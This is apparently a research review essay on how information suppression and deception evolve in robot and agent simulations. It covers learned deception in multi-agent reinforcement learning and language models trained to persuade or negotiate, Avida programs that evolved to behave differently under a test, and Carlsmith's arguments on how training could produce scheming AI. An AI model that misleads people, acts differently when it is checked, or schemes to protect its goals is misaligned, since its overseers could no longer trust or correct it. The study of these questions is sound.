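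This kind of punishment would also be hard to apply to a robot that stays dark because, unlike a robot that signals falsely, it gives the others no signal to compare with what happens next.

Cooperation can even favour deception, as Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson of Trinity College Dublin showed in a model described in The Conversation's *The evolution of lying*. The model is based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. If individuals help only those who cooperate, a cheat can keep receiving help by misrepresenting its past behaviour or its intentions, whereas an open cheat gets none. The Lausanne robots could not evolve this strategy because they could not recognise one another or remember what others had done.

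### When honesty is stable

The remaining systems produced informative signals, each for a different reason.

In *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*, Ackley and Littman (1994) simulated speakers that gained nothing directly by telling the truth. The speakers lived in small groups, communicated and bred within them, and only occasionally moved to a neighbouring group. Truthful signalling evolved, and Ackley and Littman attributed it to kin selection, since listeners were often relatives.

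Noble tested the same idea with a population arranged on a grid, but signallers did not evolve to inform their neighbours unless signalling also benefited the signallers. The results may conflict because signalling carried no penalty in Ackley and Littman's model, as Mitri points out, whereas Noble's signallers were penalised for it. If a signaller gains nothing from a response, even a small penalty can make silence the better choice.

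Mitri also cites Ezequiel Di Paolo's objection that the spatial arrangement might have stabilised honesty for reasons other than relatedness. Neighbours are also often competitors as well as relatives, so helping them can harm the helper. The Lausanne experiments largely avoided both problems because the researchers set relatedness directly and let robots from all groups compete for reproduction.

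Even unrelated foragers that compete for reproduction can evolve to advertise food. Torney, Berdahl and Couzin (2011), in *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments*, simulated 512 individuals in a turbulent flow that carried patches of food. Signallers called when in a rich patch, and nearby individuals that were doing poorly moved towards them. The turbulence often separated a forager from its patch. A signaller that had attracted company was then more likely to have another signaller nearby to lead it back.

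The strategy worked only when there were enough signallers. Above that threshold, their number rose to a stable level at which signallers and non-signallers did equally well. This happened when patch size and flow speed were both intermediate.

Torney and colleagues left out the crowding that drove the Lausanne robots to hide information. Their foragers did not use up the food or get in one another's way. A single fixed penalty represented all the disadvantages of signalling, so it was the same whether a caller attracted two others or 20. The result therefore shows that moving food can give foragers a reason to share information, but not whether that reason would outweigh severe crowding.

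*The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023), a later Lausanne experiment, is the closest comparison with the suppression study. It evolved pairs of simulated robots on a circular track with a nest and five feeding sites, only one of which had food at a time. The sender could detect the food, but the receiver could not. They could communicate only in the nest. The pair's score was the share of time the receiver spent at the food near the end of each trial, so both robots had the same interest.

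Thirty-nine of the 40 populations came to rely on when the sender's signal started, how long it lasted, or both. The researchers had expected the sender to indicate the right site by varying the signal's strength, which it was able to do. A sender returned sooner from a nearby site than from a distant one, so its arrival time was a cue to where the food was. On average, within two generations of the arrival time starting to vary with the food's location, populations began to outperform those that could not communicate.

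The process began much as it had among the competing robots, with some individuals' behaviour accidentally revealing the food and others evolving to use that information. Selection reduced the information when interests conflicted, but kept it and developed it into a signal when the two sides shared an interest.

| System | Who gains when receivers respond? | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Competing robots in Lausanne | Mainly the receivers | Dimmer lights that carried little information |
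| Noble, call to limited food | The receiver | Silence |
| De Bourcier and Wheeler, cheap threats | The signaller, if the rival retreats | Extreme bluffing |
| De Bourcier and Wheeler, expensive threats | The signaller, if the rival retreats | Mild bluffing, or understatement that receivers corrected for |
| Clark and Kimbrough | The signaller, if the deception works | Honesty under severe punishment, some deception under milder punishment |
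| Ackley and Littman | Receivers, often the signaller's relatives | Truthful signals |
| Torney and colleagues | Both, because signallers help one another find lost food | A stable number of signallers |
| Bernard and colleagues | Both | Informative signals |

### Hiding from the experimenter

In a well-known case from Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, the programs evolved behaviour that misled a researcher. Charles Ofria wanted to keep the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster while he studied another trait. The system tested each mutant separately and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then started rising again. The programs had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop replicating when they received them.

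This fits the definition of information suppression, since the test removed organisms that revealed their speed and spared those that concealed it. But the organisms had no competitor to mislead, and the test, which could not evolve in response, stayed the same until Ofria changed it. The story is also an anecdote rather than a controlled experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts selected from 90 submissions, reports it without a count of how often the behaviour evolved.

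### How much depends on the design?

The other systems suggest that some features of the Lausanne arena strongly influenced the results. The food stayed in one place throughout a trial, so a robot that had found it had little use for information from others. In Torney and colleagues' turbulent environment, a forager kept losing its food and could benefit from having others nearby.

The arena also had only one food source. Mitri expects that with several sources, robots would evolve to prefer moderately crowded places, because the most crowded source would already be full. Emitting light might then be less harmful to a feeding robot, or might even keep rivals away by making its source look crowded. Nobody has tested this in the Lausanne system.

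The lack of a fitness penalty for signalling probably mattered less for suppression. In Noble's game, a signaller that loses by sharing information does best to stay silent whether the penalty is small or large, and a larger one only favours silence more. The penalty can matter much more for bluffing, as de Bourcier and Wheeler found.

The tiny neural networks may have affected both what evolved and how quickly. A single weight was enough to turn a robot's light off at the food, so suppression was easy to evolve. Bernard and colleagues' experiment shows that populations can settle on an easier method even when another works better. When they forced senders to move at a constant speed, so that timing could no longer carry information, the populations evolved to use signal strength and scored 0.510 on average, compared with 0.472 for timing. But populations that could use timing passed the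 best score possible without communication 42 times faster, and they never switched to signal strength.

Robots might take longer to evolve suppression if their light and steering shared more network weights, because a change that reduced the light could also disrupt the steering. A network with memory would allow strategies that the Lausanne robots could not use, such as hiding food only from rivals that had pushed the robot aside before.

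### From simulation to real robots

Evolution often exploits errors in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes simulated creatures that evolved very small bodies because the simulator calculated small creatures' movements in coarser time steps. Parts of a creature could sink into the ground between steps, and when the simulator pushed them out, the creature gained free energy and drifted across the floor. A behaviour like this would not work in a physical machine.

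Loading evolved controllers into real robots is a good check against such errors. Mitri reports that the robots in the 2007 study behaved as they had in simulation, which makes it unlikely that their foraging and signalling depended on impossible physics. However, Mitri's account of the transfer omits the physical robots' scores and the treatment their genomes came from. The robots also did not evolve in the physical arena. The test therefore supports the simulator's model of how robots move and see, but only indirectly supports the claim that real robots under the same selection would evolve to hide food.

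Mitri argues more broadly for using robots because physical detail introduces effects that a modeller might not think to include. For example, a crowd of robots revealed where the food was because of the robots' bodies, their cameras and the layout of the arena, without anyone adding a rule for this. Mitri also compares two models of how cockroaches gather. The model that used robots predicted the insects' behaviour more accurately than the one that used software agents, because robots could be hidden from view behind objects and one another.

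The same detail can also mislead researchers, since a surprising result may come from a quirk of the robot that has no counterpart in animals. Mitri reviewed studies that used real or simulated robots to investigate social behaviour and classed about 72% of them as exploratory. Only about a quarter of those produced a new hypothesis that biologists could test.

In 2000, Di Paolo, Noble and Seth Bullock warned more generally that simulations are opaque thought experiments. Like a thought experiment, a simulation works out what follows from a set of assumptions but cannot by itself show that those assumptions hold in nature. It is opaque because, unlike an ordinary thought experiment, whose reasoning can be followed, it may produce a result that even its programmers cannot explain. They then have to experiment on the simulation to find out why it happened.

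The Lausanne researchers' tests with random lights, blind robots and fewer mutations make the main result much easier to understand, although the proposed feedback between emitting light and following it is still harder to judge.

Simulations are therefore best at showing that certain conditions are enough to produce an outcome. The robots show that a population can evolve to suppress information without any individual planning it, but not how often this happens among animals. Wagner and colleagues (2003), in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language*, suggest that general trends may become apparent when simulations and more traditional research agree.

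### Has anyone repeated the result?

No independent replication of the suppression result seems to have been published. The Lausanne researchers found in 2007, 2009 and 2010 that unrelated competitors evolved uninformative or unhelpful light signals, in experiments with different numbers of robots and of places at the food. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of a few runs. The repeats are weaker evidence against a mistake in the simulator or a peculiarity of the robots, because all three studies used closely related designs.

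Replication is feasible in this field. Noble and Cliff (1996), in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, repeated an influential experiment by Bruce MacLennan and Gordon Burghardt on cooperative communication and got broadly similar results. The published descriptions of the Lausanne experiment are inconsistent on some details, such as the crossover probability, so a team rebuilding it from them could run both versions to see whether the differences matter.

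In the 2007 study, robots with working lights outperformed robots without them in three of the four treatments, but scored lower in the fourth, competitive one. Later accounts have sometimes overlooked this exception. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, 2020) describes the study as showing that robots with lights did better, and concludes from this and similar work that communication evolves to give populations an advantage.

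The evidence from outside Lausanne is therefore indirect and supports only some parts of the result. Noble's separately written model also predicts that animals should keep quiet about food if sharing it puts them at a disadvantage. But it has no counterpart to the light that robots still emitted after 500 generations, or to the robots' slight remaining attraction to it, so only the Lausanne experiments support those findings.

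## Do agents trained by gradient descent learn the same behaviour?

When their interests conflict, agents trained by gradient descent also learn to share less information, and some learn to send false information. But no published experiment seems to have shown the full sequence seen in the Lausanne robots, where a behaviour first revealed information by accident and selection then made it less informative.

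Most of the experiments on learned signalling use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the agent is a neural network, training usually does this by gradient descent, which slightly adjusts all the network's weights. A single network therefore changes during training, unlike a Lausanne robot's network, which stayed fixed.

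### A game in which silence wins

Maynard Smith designed the Sir Philip Sidney game to show how signals can stay honest if they carry a penalty. One player, the donor, has some water. The other, the beneficiary, may be thirsty and can signal for the water. The donor survives for certain if it keeps the water, and with probability *U* if it gives the water away. The beneficiary survives for certain if it gets the water. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies, and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability *V*.

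Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, let two learning agents play this game. Each agent's reward was its own chance of survival plus *r* times the other's, where *r* is their relatedness. Hamilton's rule then says when the donor should give. If the beneficiary is not thirsty, the condition is

*r*(1 − *V*) > 1 − *U*

and if it is thirsty, *r* > 1 − *U*. A weak signal lowered the beneficiary's chance of survival by 25% and a strong one by 75%. The researchers ran the game 1,000 times for each combination of values, with 500 rounds per run.

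| *r* | *V* | *U* | Best choice for the donor | Runs in which the donor learned it | Runs in which the beneficiary learned silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Keep the water | 97.1% | 83.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Give it | 94.6% | 46.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Give it | 48.2% | 82.4% |

Silence was the beneficiary's most common strategy in all three cases. Signalling carried a penalty, and the donor's best choice did not depend on the signal. The same happened when Noble's receivers responded whether or not they received a signal.

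The silence hid no information, however, because the beneficiary was thirsty either in every round of a run or in none. The agents were also always related, with an *r* of at least 0.5.

These agents used Q-learning rather than gradient descent on a network. In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and updates one entry at a time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi plotted these estimates over the rounds, but the curves settle at around round 50 mainly because the agents acted at random until then, so they are little evidence of whether silence would otherwise have come gradually or suddenly.

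### How much conflict can a channel survive?

Economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how conflict limits communication when messages are free. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies their result to agents that learn to communicate. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants the guess to be right, but the sender wants it to be too high by an amount *b*. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. The largest possible number of intervals is the largest whole number *N* for which

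2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

If *b* is 0.01, the sender can distinguish up to seven intervals. If *b* is 0.1, it can distinguish only two, and at 0.25 or above its messages carry no information.

For *b* = 0.1, the two intervals run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The receiver guesses the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, halfway between those two guesses, so it has no preference between the messages. Senders with lower numbers prefer the lower guess and those with higher numbers prefer the higher one, so all of them report their interval truthfully. If the messages were more precise, senders would exaggerate and receivers would stop believing them.

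The theorem describes the outcomes that learning can settle on, but not whether agents will reach them. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), two agents had to divide a set of items. Selfish agents learned to negotiate when their messages had a built-in meaning in the task, but not when they had to give meaning to arbitrary symbols. Agents that were also rewarded for the other agent's success could use the symbols.

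*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) showed that standard reinforcement learning can produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict. The researchers used a sender-receiver game in which they could set the conflict anywhere from 0° (none) to 180° (complete). The messages carried less information as the conflict grew, and almost none once it reached about 120°. The study mainly compared degrees of conflict, not stages of training.

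The study also returned to the negotiation game, where one agent learned to mask its messages. This form of information suppression is probably the closest parallel to the robots' dimming among the experiments with small networks. However, the agent masked messages in a channel meant for communication, while the robots dimmed an accidental cue.

### One selfish agent in a trusting team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that moved around a grid and sent lists of numbers to others nearby. They first trained a team to maximise its total reward. Then they replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own success, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed fixed. Finally, they let the team learn again.

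In two tasks, six agents earned rewards for entering cells that no agent had visited. In the third task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking one another. The table shows the selfish agent's average reward.

| Task | Unable to send messages | Able to send messages | After the team learned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the whole area | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Explore one side of the area | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
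| Reach assigned goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct what an agent had observed from the message it sent. The network worked well on the team's messages, but it decoded the selfish agent's messages into false observations. Those messages gave the rest of the team a false picture of which cells had been visited, even if the selfish agent had only switched to a different code, because its teammates still used the old one.

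False messages gave the agents no advantage in an environment without competition. This matches the role of competition in the Lausanne experiments.

The selfish agent was far more successful at misleading others than the robots seem to have been, probably because the other agents could not adapt at first. The robots' responses to light evolved alongside their signals, so no robot had a fixed audience to exploit. Once the other agents could adapt too, the selfish agent earned less than it had when it could not send messages.

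The other reason is the training method, which adjusted the selfish agent's weights according to how its messages changed the other agents' actions and whether those changes helped the selfish agent. A message that sent a teammate the wrong way could therefore receive credit directly. In Lausanne, the program used only each robot's final score, which combined the effect of one flash of light with everything else that happened in ten trials.

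Blumenkamp and Prorok tracked rewards throughout training, but not how truthful the messages were. The selfish agent may have misled its teammates from early on, or its messages may first have become uninformative and only later misleading.

### Language models that compete for an audience

A language model has already learned many ways to mislead people from its training text, so competition does not have to create this ability and may only make the model use it more.

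In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

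One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the text that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Neither method directly rewarded or penalised truth. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts against the original descriptions for false or misleading claims. In the table, a win rate of 50% means that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

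| Task | Model | Misleading texts before training | Win rate after rejection fine-tuning | Misleading texts | Win rate after text feedback | Misleading texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 50.1% | 1.43% | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 52.4% | 6.97% | 53.0% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | 54.2% | 6.41% | 54.9% | 6.41% |
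| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 55.4% | 3.97% | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | 52.8% | 6.64% | 52.4% | 5.53% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

The study's abstract overstates the trade-offs in its table by combining results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

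Some of the relative increases also represent very few texts. El and Zou tested the sales models on 1,024 products. If each model wrote one pitch per product, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about nine to 15 after rejection fine-tuning, a 57% increase. Qwen's pitches were hardly more popular than before, so the increase was not a trade-off for success. It may have been a side effect of imitating more enthusiastic writing, or chance.

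The gain in persuasiveness with simulated customers also appeared in a test with people, where Llama's pitches after text feedback won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) with those of the untrained model.

Like the robots' selection, rejection fine-tuning keeps only the winners. But the simulated audience never learned from being misled, so nothing made false claims less effective as they became more common. The models also tended to add information rather than withhold it. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention the material of a watch case, while the version trained with text feedback said it was silicone, which the product description did not support.

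El and Zou measured the models only before and after a single pass through the training data, so their results cannot show when misleading claims began to increase or whether they increased steadily.

### Strategies rewritten in words

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, go further and conclude that deception can emerge spontaneously and become evolutionarily stable. They put six language models in 50 scenarios where two bidders competed for a client. In one, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Each bidder could honestly promise only one of these terms, because one needed 21 days and the other charged at least $6,500.

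After a session, a bidder reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. This was not gradient descent, because no weights changed. In the main experiments, the bidder revised its strategy only once. The table gives averages over the six models when their instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
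| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Sessions won | 6% | 37% |

Even the least deceptive model made false claims in 84% of sessions before it had revised anything, so the experiment cannot show how deception originates. At most, it shows that models refine deceptive behaviour they already have.

Even the evidence for refinement is uncertain, because the figures before revision match those from a separate test in which each bidder sent a single message. In that test, the two bidders' win rates never add up to more than 20%, although the client had been told to choose one of them. In the longer debates, they add up to 100%. It is hard to tell how much the revision helped without a reliable baseline. If the sessions after revision were longer, the bidders also had more chances to make false claims.

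Evolutionary stability is an even stronger claim. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot spread once almost everyone uses it. Testing this requires a population in which successful strategies become more common, which Ying and colleagues did not have. They could have started with 95 deceptive bidders and five honest ones, let the more successful bidders replace the less successful ones, and seen whether honesty spread.

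The researchers' own results suggest that honesty might do well. When they encouraged bidders to compete honestly, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every session in a smaller test, although it still made some false claims. However, strategies that encouraged deception transferred better to new scenarios. Qwen3-Max won all of the new sessions with a deceptive strategy but only 67% with one meant to be honest. That comparison used just nine new scenarios, and the researchers had told the model which kind of strategy to develop.

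### What changes during training?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did follow behaviour through training. They trained a language model to buy products from another model that did not learn. The buyer had a private budget *B*, the seller had a private cost *C*, and the buyer's reward for a deal at price *P* was

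(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

For example, with a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, buying at $35 earned 0.75. Failing to reach a deal earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1.

Before training, the buyer's first offer was usually close to its budget, which gave the seller a strong hint of a figure it could not see. These offers fell sharply during the first 12 rounds of training. From round 12 to round 20, many negotiations ended without a deal because the offers were too low. The buyer then learned to support low offers with better arguments, and its share of the savings rose again until round 60.

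This looks much like the robots' dimming. But a low first offer also gives the seller a low starting point for bargaining, so the buyer would have a reason to offer less even if the seller could infer nothing about the budget.

A lower offer may not hide the budget. If the buyer always offers 60% of its budget, a seller that knows this can divide the offer by 0.6 to get the exact budget. Liu and colleagues measured the average ratio of offer to budget, which can fall while the offers remain just as informative. Counting how often the robots signalled had the same weakness.

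Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured honesty directly in a similar bargaining game. GPT-5.2 rated how truthful the agents were about the price they would accept, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both prices, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 across five untrained models, close to "misleading but technically true".

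This dishonesty did not help much at first. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the seller and knew both prices, it got only 29% of the available gain, compared with 48% when both sides knew them. The models had therefore learned the behaviour in earlier training, not from its success in this game. Reinforcement learning on profit then made them better at bargaining and less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they became more aggressive, sellers did better than buyers, and the two sides gained less in total than the models had before this training.

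Training models to serve a conflicting interest does not always make them lie more often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no significant increase in lying after training that favoured a company's interests. Training that graded models on deception made their lies more successful but not clearly more common, while training for honesty reduced lying. The experiments covered only a few models and a modest number of conversations, so they could have missed a small increase. Counting lies alone would also miss a model that became more deceptive because its lies succeeded more often.

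Negotiating language can also change without a change in honesty. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compared small language models at several stages of training and found that they increasingly used phrases such as "final offer". In a simulated job negotiation, the share of messages with this kind of language rose from 2% to 43%. A final offer is a bluff only if the model would accept less. Researchers could check by rejecting the offer and seeing whether the model makes another.

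### An experiment still to be done

Agents trained by gradient descent most resemble the evolved robots in that their messages become less informative when the sender loses by sharing what it knows. The resemblance is less consistent for false messages. These worked best against receivers that could not adapt, whereas the robots that followed light could evolve.

Language models may also favour false claims over silence because their tasks require them to say something. A sales model has to write a pitch and a bidder has to make a proposal, whereas a robot could turn off its light.

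There is no experiment in which learning agents reveal something by accident, others learn to use it, and the first agents can then learn to hide it. The foragers in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* completed the first two steps, although under competition, following others was worthwhile only when the agents could see further. A target was temporarily empty after use, and it was more likely to have refilled by the time a distant forager arrived. But the simulator automatically marked successful foragers, so they could not hide their success. They also did not learn by gradient descent.

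The Lausanne arena could be adapted for such an experiment. Each robot would have its own network, trained by gradient descent to increase the robot's time at the food. In one version the networks would control the lights, and in another the lights would flash at random. Researchers would save every network at regular intervals and calculate the information index, *I*, separately for each training run. They could also compare two training methods, one that credits a robot for changing its rivals' actions and one that uses only the robot's own score. If luring appeared only with the first, that would help explain why Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent learned to mislead others so effectively.

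An experiment with language models that negotiate should use a cue to the buyer's budget that, unlike a first offer, has no other use in the negotiation. For example, a buyer with a large budget might ask more questions about expensive extras. Researchers could test how accurately a separate model predicts the budget from these questions at each stage of training, then repeat the training with a seller that never sees them. If the questions became less revealing only when the seller could read them, the buyer would have learned to suppress a cue.

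## Does the evolutionary route carry over to training one large model?

The competing robots could evolve to emit less light near the food in small steps because each reduction helped the robot that made it. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, ask whether training could produce a more dangerous disposition in the same way. A model that understood its own training could behave well because it had worked out that good behaviour earns reward, which they call training gaming. If the model does this to gain power or freedom for its own later aims, they call it scheming. Training might produce a schemer through a series of small, rewarded steps, or it might need a jump that gradient descent cannot make.

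Carlsmith (2023) examined the arguments on both sides in *Scheming AIs* and put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than a human and understood its situation.

### Could small steps lead to scheming?

A schemer needs a goal that reaches beyond the episode, Carlsmith's term for the period whose results can affect the reward. Without such a goal, it would gain nothing by getting through training unchanged. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire such a goal.

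The goal might arise for reasons that have nothing to do with training gaming. For example, if developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it might acquire the goal of collecting coins with no time limit, because during training this leads to the same behaviour as collecting coins now. If it later came to understand its training, it could work out that it would collect the most coins by behaving well until nobody could modify it. The model's own planning would supply the last part of the scheming, so gradient descent would not have to build the scheming step by step. The model's reasons for behaving well could therefore change suddenly after a long series of small changes to its weights.

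Carlsmith thinks the origin of the ambitious long-term goal is one of the weaker parts of this story. Training does not directly reward a model for pursuing anything after the episode, and it penalises a model that gives up reward now for coins later. Developers can offer the model that trade and train it to refuse. But their tests may miss some goals, and a model that already understands its training may refuse the trade to protect its goal. A capable model trained to predict large amounts of text may be close to this understanding before the tests begin.

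Alternatively, gradient descent might create a long-term goal because the goal leads to training gaming. Carlsmith sets out the argument for this in four steps:

1. When the model comes to understand its situation, its goal does not yet earn it the maximum reward.
2. By then, the model knows enough about the world to game its training.
3. The easiest way for gradient descent to bring the model to the maximum reward is to turn it into a schemer.
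4. Gradient descent therefore turns it into a schemer.

The first premise would be false if developers had already given the model a goal it could pursue honestly and still earn full reward. Carlsmith thinks giving a model such a goal is harder than avoiding goals that lead to scheming. The second premise follows almost directly from what it means for a model to understand its situation, so most of the dispute is about the third.

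The main objection to it is that gradient descent works in small increments. A gradient measures how the reward would change if the weights changed very slightly, so a distant set of weights with a higher reward doesn't influence training unless a path of small improvements leads there. In an example that Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, removing the time limit from a goal turns "coins in this episode" into "coins over all time" and creates a schemer. But extending the time limit by an hour probably wouldn't increase the reward, especially if developers can still modify the model during that hour.

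Carlsmith compares this with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to his synapses seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future instead. Such a change is even harder to make if scheming requires new planning machinery as well as a new goal.

Unlike the fitness valleys that kept robots from switching conventions, this obstacle doesn't require the intermediate forms to do worse. If they do no better than the starting form, gradient descent has no slope to follow.

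Carlsmith gives two reasons not to rely on the objection. First, people have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve through small improvements, and intuition may be an even poorer guide to what is reachable in a network with billions of weights. Second, part of the model might begin to scheme for unrelated reasons, such as a long-term curiosity that is one of the model's many drives. Gradient descent could then keep increasing that part's influence, since each increase would raise the reward a little. The robots' dimming resembles this second case, because selection acted on differences that already existed.

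Even if a path to scheming exists, a path to honest behaviour may be shorter. Carlsmith's argument for scheming is that many ambitious, long-term goals would lead to it, so one of them is probably close to whatever goal the model has. Similarly, if there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of a house, the nearest is probably Chinese. But that becomes less likely if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood. Goals that lead to scheming may be clustered in the same way, since a model concerned only with the current episode would have to extend its time horizon to reach any of them.

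Earlier training has also pushed the model towards whatever earns reward. Correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty may take less change than replacing it with a plan to seize power, especially if the model's goal consists of many habits that are all directed at the present task. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which uses some of the model's capacity. Carlsmith considers incrementalism a relatively strong objection to this second route but does not think it rules it out.

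### One equation for evolution and training

Once a behaviour exists, researchers can describe its spread with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*p*/d*t* = *p* × (*u* − *ū*)

Here *p* is the behaviour's share of the population, *u* is its payoff and *ū* is the average payoff across the population. A behaviour's share grows faster the further its payoff is above average, but the growth also depends on how common the behaviour already is. If its share is zero, it stays at zero however large its advantage would be.

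The same equation describes one kind of reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods adjust a network so that actions with above-average rewards become more likely. A "natural" policy gradient measures the size of each adjustment by how much it changes the action probabilities, rather than the weights. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) derived a learning rule that applies a natural gradient to the network's output. If there is only one situation, with a fixed set of actions that each have their own adjustable number, the rule is identical to the replicator equation in discrete steps.

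Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that training a network by selecting among very small random mutations to its weights is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. Averaging over many independent runs cancels the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent.

The Lausanne experiments satisfy these conditions only loosely. Their mutations were not always small. If the eight bits of a weight encode an ordinary binary number, flipping the first bit moves the weight by about 1, half its range. Whitelam and colleagues also assume a loss function, a fixed measure of how badly a network performs, but a robot's score depended on how its rivals behaved.

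Language models also depart from the simple equation, because all their responses come from the same weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a "replicator-like" equation, with added noise, for how a response's probability changes during reinforcement learning. In it, a response's growth also depends on the rewards of other responses, including responses to other prompts.

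### How long a rare behaviour stays rare

The replicator equation can make a continuous process look sudden. Take two behaviours, one of which earns 0.1 more than the other at each step. If *p* is the share of the better one, it exceeds the average by 0.1 × (1 − *p*), so

d*p*/d*t* = 0.1 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then grow by about 10.5% per step. The time needed to get from one share to another is

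*t* = 10 × ln(final odds / initial odds)

Going from 50% to 90% raises the odds from 1 to 9, which takes 10 × ln 9, or about 22 steps. A behaviour that starts at one in a million takes many more.

| Step | Share if it starts at 50% | Share if it starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 22 | 90% | 0.0009% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.015% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 116 | over 99.9% | 10% |
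| 138 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 160 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The rare behaviour takes 116 steps to reach 10% of responses and only 44 more to reach 90%, although its advantage stays the same throughout. Researchers who tested the model every 50 steps would find the behaviour in 0.015% of responses at step 50, 2% at step 100 and 77% at step 150.

The robots had no such waiting period because they started out dark about half the time. So the few dozen generations they took to go dark cannot be used to estimate how long a rare disposition would take to spread.

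Ordinary policy gradient makes the wait much longer. As Hennes and colleagues explain, its updates contain the action's probability as an extra factor, so rare actions grow even more slowly than under the replicator equation. With the same two behaviours, the equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = 0.2 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

It now takes about five million steps to get from one in a million to 10%, and then about 133 more to reach 90%. A step is not the same amount of training in the two methods, but in the second method, getting to 10% takes far longer relative to getting from 10% to 90%.

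These equations also treat a share of one in a million as a continuous quantity, although real training samples a limited number of responses. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note that analyses based on replicator dynamics often leave out the chance effects of such sampling. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, for example, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on 12,800 of its own responses per run. A behaviour with a constant probability of one in a million per response would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in a run. Training cannot reward a response that the model never gives, although rewards for similar responses may make it more likely.

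During reinforcement learning, a model's success rate on a single task can rise suddenly from 0.5% to 90% while its average over dozens of tasks improves steadily. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said this in a podcast interview, according to Zhang's Chinese-language report *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. The replicator equation would produce such a rise without any sudden change in the training.

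### Choosing among behaviours that a model already has

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours in this way. They first taught a small language model three policies for answering multiple-choice questions labelled by year. Each policy answered questions labelled up to its cut-off year and refused later ones. The policies with cut-offs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training examples.

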